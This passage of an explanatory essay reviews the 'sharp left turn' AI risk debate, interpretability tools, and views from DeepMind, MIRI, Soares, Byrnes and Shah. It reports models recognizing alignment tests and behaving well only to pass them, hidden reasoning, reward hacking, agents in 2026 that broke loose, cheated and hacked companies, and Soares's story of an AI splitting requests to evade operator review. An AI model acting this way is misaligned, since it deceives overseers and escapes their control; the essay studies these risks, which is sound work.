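where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action. Anything that U leaves out counts for nothing. If U rewards health and wealth but omits privacy, for instance, the agent will give up all of people's privacy for the smallest gain in health. The authors say only a small set of utility functions would be safe for such an agent to maximize, and the preserved goals would have to land in that set.

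"Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model" argues that a sharp left turn is unlikely to produce a maximizer. Humans became more goal-directed as they got better at planning and at understanding the world, but they still have many inconsistent preferences. Full coherence may be very hard to reach. This is somewhat reassuring, but a system could do great damage with a badly chosen goal without being perfectly coherent. Humans, the paper's own example, outdid every other animal without full coherence.

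The model could also fail to preserve its goals because it is bad at introspection and misses subtle changes to them, or because it is bad at planning and accepts a modification that alters them much later. Preserving beneficial goals might require a deep understanding of what people want, which a model probably won't have before the jump. It may have only a proxy that works well enough in the situations it has met so far.

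The DeepMind team still considers finding an aligned model beforehand more promising than aligning a possibly misaligned one during the transition. The team gives three main reasons to be skeptical of its plan: goal-aligned models are hard to find, reflecting on goals may require the general planning ability that arrives only with the sharp left turn, and developers may not be able to see enough of what happens inside the model to help it.

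### Objections from the comments

One commenter argued that the plan guards against the wrong failure. In the commenter's view, the danger is that a model could preserve its goals perfectly, but those goals could stop producing what people want. For example, the same taste for sweetness that led our ancestors to ripe fruit now leads people to candy, because the options have changed.

Krakovna replied that she counts generalizing goals correctly as part of preserving them, and agreed that doing so is a significant challenge for the plan. She expected that a model sufficiently aligned to the goal of helping people would ask for feedback when its basic concepts changed. That helps only if that goal itself generalizes well, which is the point in dispute. Another respondent, apparently one of her co-authors, agreed with the commenter, conceded that "we ignore this problem by assuming goal-alignment",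 and added that a lot depends on the model having beneficial goals before the turn.

This concession prompted a further objection that if most of the human work of aligning a system has to happen well before the sharp left turn, the concept does not seem to matter much for decisions. The objection is largely right about which research to do, since developers would want to give a model good goals in any case, but the concept still affects the schedule. If capabilities grow slowly, developers can find out that a goal generalizes badly and try again, whereas a sharp left turn may leave no second attempt. The search has a third branch, restarting when a jump in capabilities approaches, only for this reason.

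Another commenter questioned the order of the search, arguing that an AI cannot have the goal of human flourishing before it understands what humans and flourishing are. The commenter thought this understanding required situational awareness. Until it has that awareness, the AI has at best a rough pointer to the right concepts. Soares had raised a similar problem for ELK. He imagined scanning mammals' brains throughout evolution and waiting until they could represent genetic fitness before correcting their motives. He warned that an AI's concepts might rapidly become unreadable to the tool used to read them.

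The commenter therefore proposed asking whether goals stay safe as the AI becomes aware of its situation. For example, a trading program built to maximize money could be safe if it noticed that money was only a stand-in for satisfying people's preferences. The user momom2 replied that this example skips the critical step. The program might understand what money was for and still maximize it, because its training rewarded money. momom2 also thought that making goals safe before situational awareness is fairly easy, since a system at that stage is not capable enough to threaten humanity. But a weak system's harmlessness is little evidence of what goals it will have later, so this reply does not solve the search procedure's problem.

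Part of the disagreement comes from the term "situational awareness". A different commenter pointed out that it usually means understanding that one is inside a training process, but in part 2 it also refers to the ability to reason about one's goals. A model could have either ability without the other. The argument about deceptive alignment depends on the first, while step 2 depends on the second.

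### How far the detection tools have come

Researchers have made progress on detecting one kind of situational awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes a case involving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

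Anthropic's researchers identified a direction in the model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) that corresponded to recognizing a test. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8%. The subtraction only partly suppressed the recognition, so the rate could be higher without any recognition. Changing activations can also have side effects, which Google DeepMind calls a core difficulty for such experiments. The 8% is how often the model misbehaved in these tests, not the probability that it has bad goals. The result still resembles the failure in the invented example, where a misaligned model passes every test it recognizes.

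A newer method comes closer to what ELK was meant to do in part 2. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn activations into text and a second copy to turn that text back into activations. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information the text must contain. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. The training does not directly reward text that is faithful to the model's thinking, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods.

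Other tools detect narrower signals. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers, though they present it as preliminary. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn reward and describes probes (small classifiers that read activations) for detecting it. Step 1 requires determining what a model would pursue with much greater abilities, which is harder than detecting that it is cheating now.

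These results also suggest that the search is hard to carry out in the intended order. Language models learn from text that describes AI systems and how companies train them, so they can learn a lot about their situation before developers have shaped their goals. Developers who strictly follow the first branch might then reject nearly every candidate. If they don't restart, they have to assess the goals of a model that may already be aware of the assessment.

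Progress on reading a model's goals is harder to assess. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim, because even a nearly complete account of a network seemed far out of reach. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. It argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, researchers would still have to work out the whole model's goals from those neurons, which is the high-level problem part 2 described in 2022.

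In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original versions, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Researchers had deliberately trained some of the models to misbehave, so the auditor's findings could be checked against a known answer. Developers carrying out step 1 would not have one. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it. A model can therefore pass a test for hazardous knowledge while still having it, and a test of its goals could mislead in the same way.

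Developers may learn less from reading a model's written reasoning as more of its thinking happens internally. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to fully understand networks toward work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

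Lindsey treats this as a reason to improve tools that read activations directly. It is also an early and partial instance of claim 2, since a technique that worked on one generation of models works less well on the next. The technique has weakened before any sharp left turn, at the stage when developers following the two-step plan would need it to find a goal-aligned model. The plan could still work if the technique weakened only during the turn, when the model is supposed to preserve its own goals.

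## How critics, MIRI and the authors later judged the idea

Krakovna reviewed part 1 about a year later, when users of the forum LessWrong looked back at posts from 2022. She still endorsed the division into claims and said that writing it had helped her understand the sharp left turn threat model "better (or at all)". But she thought the post should have compared those claims with the consensus threat model, an account of AI risk that her team published in November 2022. She now saw the sharp left turn as a special case of the consensus model.

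### The consensus threat model

In the consensus model, two kinds of training failure lead to an AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes much the same two causes of misalignment and gives an experiment for each. One is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no more accurate. The other is goal misgeneralization. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

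Neither experiment involves power, but power helps with almost any goal, including a wrong one. *Threat Model Literature Review* (zac_kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022), to which all four part 1 authors contributed, summarizes several accounts of how such failures could end in catastrophe. In Ajeya Cotra's account, a company uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on many different tasks. Alex becomes a good planner and learns how its training works and what its evaluators want to see. It behaves well because good behavior earns reward. Later, many copies of Alex automate research, human control weakens, and Alex takes over to protect whatever it is pursuing. Its abilities can grow gradually throughout.

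| Claim | Sharp left turn | Consensus model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, far generalization | Required | Required |
| 1a, all at once | Optional | Not required |
| 1b, a jump | Optional | Not required |
| 2, failing techniques | Strong form: developers need techniques of a different kind | Weak form: existing techniques miss something in a more powerful system |
| 3, no intervention | Required | Required |

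Krakovna thought the consensus model probably needs the weak form of claim 2, because deceptive alignment can arise only if some alignment technique fails, such as when interpretability tools don't detect deceptive reasoning. She expected that most such failures would not mean the techniques were fundamentally inadequate. Developers might fix these weak failures by improving existing tools, whereas a strong failure requires a new kind of tool.

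The consensus model assumes less than the sharp left turn, so it is at least as likely. If it had a 10% chance of coming true, and sharp left turns accounted for a fifth of that, ruling them out would still leave an 8% risk. A researcher can therefore doubt Soares's scenario, as several of Krakovna's colleagues did in the 2022 survey, and still consider misalignment a serious danger.

### Whether language models are consequentialists

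Part 1 had speculated that the core of general intelligence might be consequentialism. Shah's own threat model, which *Threat Model Literature Review* describes, explains how training could produce it. He imagines a crude search that makes small random changes to a network's parameters and keeps each change that improves performance on the training task. If the task is hard enough, he expects the search to find a program that approximates this rule:

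chosen plan = the plan *a* with the highest M(W(*a*))

Here W predicts the consequences of a plan and M scores them. The danger is that M may differ from the measure of performance used in training. No real network could check every possible plan, so the program could only approximate the rule. The review lists the form of that approximation as a key uncertainty.

Looking back at the survey, Krakovna wrote that the best language models seemed "surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability". She still expected them to be one of the safest routes to AGI in this respect. Their ability to deceive seemed to lag a bit behind their usefulness for alignment research, though she warned that this could change. She had become somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation. She had not repeated the survey, but she guessed that her team's opinions of Yudkowsky's arguments had stayed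 about the same or shifted toward disagreement.

Her remark about consequentialism describes the models of 2023, and later agents fit it less well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and reached the internet. Swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access, and by July agents were hacking other companies. Acquiring resources to complete a task is consequentialist behavior, though it does not show that the agents had goals beyond their tasks.

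### Soares on deception

Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) describes a problem that he could not find in the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind's alignment team. Researchers at large laboratories had told him that training an AI not to deceive people had a decent chance of working. He replies that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts that training can remove. He argues that if deceiving its operators would help an AI reach its objectives, that is a fact about the world, and a general intelligence is good at exploiting such facts.

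He illustrates this with an AI that designs experiments and sends the instructions to a biology laboratory. Training gave it internal mechanisms that shut down any thought leading toward deception. Long instructions cause delays because the operators stop to review them, but the AI cannot think about the review. It sees only that longer instructions bring longer delays, and it extrapolates that there is a small chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years.

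The AI tries to work out which instructions cause delays, but its reasoning keeps halting as it gets close to the answer. Another part of the system detects the halts and applies a method that has worked before, translating the stuck problem into an abstract graph and searching for a solution there. The graph includes the operators and how carefully each one checks. The solution it finds is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so smaller requests first. The mechanisms that block deception never operated on graphs, and extending them to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

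Soares calls the story implausible and overly specific. It shows one way that harmless habits of thought could combine into deception, but not how often they would. Still, it offers a mechanism for claim 2 that needs no jump in training. The AI can learn the translation trick slowly on innocent problems and become deceptive only when it first applies the finished trick to its operators.

This is a problem for part 2's search procedure, which restarts training at early signs of deceptive alignment. Until the AI combines its habits of thought, it has no deceptive plan to detect, so it would pass even an accurate test. Soares says developers could either build an AI with objectives that deception would not actually serve, or make sure that the AI never combines those habits into a deceptive plan. Part 2's requirement of beneficial goals attempts the first, while a detector of deceptive thoughts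 helps only with the second. Soares thinks the second requires a much deeper understanding of the AI's mind than its supporters expect.

### The mechanism in Soares's original post

Krakovna had complained that Soares did not make clear how a sharp left turn would happen in a machine learning system. *Sharp Left Turn*, a review of his post by another reader, argues that people in the field keep overlooking the mechanism he described. Early in training, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goals. Gradient descent favors a more coherent agent because it performs better. But that agent stores its goals differently, and the training signal doesn't require them to match the earlier ones. Developers could therefore test the earlier network thoroughly and learn little about the later agent's goals.

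If this is right, it threatens the second step of part 2's plan, because gradient descent replaces the model that was supposed to protect its goals. But the argument also depends on the new goals being largely independent of the old ones. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps and reuses what is already there, so a coherent agent might inherit the aims of the parts it developed from. The review includes no experiment that tests this, and its author admits that they have not worked on the problem and do not understand it well.

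The review also suggests that Soares's post may not be well written for a general reader. Soares had introduced it by saying he was "not terribly happy with it" but thought it better than nothing.

MIRI's later introduction to its case, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), puts less weight on the sharp left turn. Its five key points include the claims that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe, but they don't include a sudden jump. Bensinger and colleagues do expect human-level systems to lead quickly to superintelligence, and they cite Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

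### Pope and Byrnes on evolution

Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that human evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. In Byrnes's summary, Pope attributes humanity's leap to humans passing ideas to one another at a far higher rate than other animals do. Language models already absorb ideas at something like the human rate, so they have already gone through the change that set humans apart, and Pope sees no reason to expect another of the same kind.

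Byrnes replies that this covers only one of three ingredients of progress: people generate and share ideas, select the ones that make sense, and keep building on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models lacked the full combination to any significant degree. A chatbot could often tell whether an idea was plausible, but it did not permanently correct its knowledge as a result. The notes that coding agents now keep between sessions supply some of what was missing.

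The two also disagree about what would limit a fast-improving AI. Pope allows that an AI could advance quickly by gathering new data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists do. Byrnes compares experiments to fuel and judgment to the engine and steering wheel, since some scientists make far more lasting progress per measurement than others. This matters for claim 3 because it affects how well outsiders could track a dangerous gain. They could count experiments and training runs if Pope is right, but they would have little to count if Byrnes is right, because an AI could then get far ahead by thinking harder about existing papers.

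Byrnes nevertheless agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to support detailed conclusions. He replaces the evolution analogy with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs human brains and their innate drives, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago and returns today. A person's learning over a lifetime corresponds to an AI's training. Ev would be surprised by ice cream and video games, and by people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she had designed. Humans themselves invented these options, which did not exist during her tests. They could still learn about the world in the new conditions, but nothing kept their behavior in line with her intentions.

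Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have both argued that such a designer should be fairly pleased, because people still want children and may one day spread through the universe. Byrnes thinks the question has no answer, because the designer, Ev, might have wanted humans to pass on DNA specifically, or any molecule that does the same job. Either wish would have led her to the same design, and her tests could not distinguish between them because only DNA existed then.

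Byrnes would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years, and he expects people to squander that time. Such a transition would count as a sharp left turn on the broad reading of part 1 but hardly on the narrow one.

### Does alignment generalize further?

Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities, the opposite of Soares's thesis. As Byrnes explains it, knowing what people want is usually easier than knowing how to achieve it. Byrnes does not know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he knows he does not want one made. An AI that has learned people's preferences could therefore apply them to things nobody can do yet, and it could ask or act cautiously when unsure.

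The super-plague is an easy case because people can already describe it and have an opinion about it, whereas Ev had no opinion about video games. Byrnes mainly objects that Millidge's argument starts with an AI robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient, while the pessimists doubt that this motivation would survive as the AI repeatedly changes its own ideas and options. Kumar's example of fine-tuning with few resources left the same question open in 2022.

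Much then depends on how closely people supervise the AI. Developers need not be away for 100,000 years, as Ev was. Byrnes considers supervision during use more promising than testing beforehand, but he points out that an AI running a company has to keep working out things its supervisors did not anticipate. In the comments under his post, he granted that the problem would disappear if the AIs always shared their supervisors' concepts, powers and ways of thinking, and developers continuously realigned them, but he called that assumption dubious.

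### DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Google DeepMind's technical approach to AGI safety, published in April 2025, relies partly on an assumption of "approximate continuity", which is that general capabilities improve fairly smoothly as computing power, research effort and data increase. The assumption allows for sudden gains that are not too large, frequent or general. A model might suddenly improve at one narrow task, but its other skills would still limit what it could do. The assumption therefore excludes the combination of claims 1a and 1b, a jump in many domains at once. It lets developers prepare for the next foreseeable systems without a method that works for arbitrarily capable ones.

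The evidence comes mostly from broad tests. Owen found in 2024 that researchers could predict a model's overall score on two large benchmarks to within 20 percentage points when extrapolating to ten times as much computing power. Individual tasks are less predictable, but a literature search found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step. The two cases that DeepMind describes both involved roughly ten times more training computation.

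Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model must get ten words right in a row, with the same independent chance *p* for each:

P(whole answer correct) = *p*¹⁰

If *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and then to 0.99, the score rises from 11% to 60% and then to 90%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but a test that accepts only complete answers shows a leap. DeepMind acknowledges that this is only partly reassuring, because people often care about the complete answer. An AI that can finish a cyberattack poses a danger that an AI that gets only most of the steps right does not.

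DeepMind also considered mechanisms close to those in part 1. The most convincing, in its view, were threshold effects, such as a level of coherent reasoning that gives a model many new abilities at once, but it thought a large jump from them was unlikely. It was more concerned that someone outside the company might discover a new way of using a model already on the market. Users would then gain abilities that no one had tested for safety, much as in part 1's analogy to few-shot prompting.

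The assumption says nothing about how fast capabilities grow by the calendar. DeepMind considers it plausible that AI will speed up AI research, and it uses a simple economic model to show how. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips *c*, the efficiency *A* of AI software grows according to

dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^γ, with γ = λ − β + 1

where θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If λ/β is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. In computer chess, where the data are best, researchers estimated the ratio at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimate in several other fields was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin, so the question remains open.

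Capabilities could thus grow smoothly per unit of research and still leave people very little time to respond, which is one of the routes to claim 3. DeepMind's answer is to have AI do most of the safety research as well, so that this research speeds up too. Developers would need AI systems they can trust with that work before the acceleration begins. Part 2 had a similar requirement, since its plan relied on a goal-aligned model to manage the transition.

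### Shah's view

Shah, who co-wrote part 2, now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. He gave his personal view in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, published in June 2026. He said that catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but that he has seen no compelling argument that it will happen by default. He thinks the techniques companies already use and refine will probably prevent it.

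One of Shah's reasons is that developers train models on tasks that last a week or a month at most. If they accidentally rewarded a model for deception, he would expect it to cheat for a high score within that period. Taking over the world makes sense only for a model with much longer-term goals. Shah thinks short-term cheating could generalize into such goals, but he does not consider this the default prediction. He accepted that Yudkowsky's arguments make misaligned goals plausible but did not see how they make them extremely likely.

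Shah also expects to see many of the problems in advance and work on them step by step, but he conceded that this cannot cover everything. At some point AI systems become powerful enough to take over, and a system that can recognize that point could behave well until then. Alignment techniques have to keep working past that point, so his account still includes a version of claim 2, even without a jump in capabilities.

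He does not base his optimism on how well current models behave. He originally worried about systems whose arguments people cannot follow and whose reasoning is too alien to monitor, and he said current systems are not like that. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) likewise calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

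Wiblin, who interviewed Shah, dates the recording to 4 December 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026. Those incidents partly support Shah, because serious misbehavior became visible while people could still stop it. But Yudkowsky and colleagues say that OpenAI did not begin to disclose what had happened until the end of July, after its agents had hacked other companies.

Shah's team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, according to a passage from the interview quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *rohin shah on agi safety*. He said the team does not aim to solve the alignment of superintelligence before doing anything else. This approach makes sense if each generation of AI is similar enough to the last for developers to apply what they have learned, but Soares argues that at some point it will not be.
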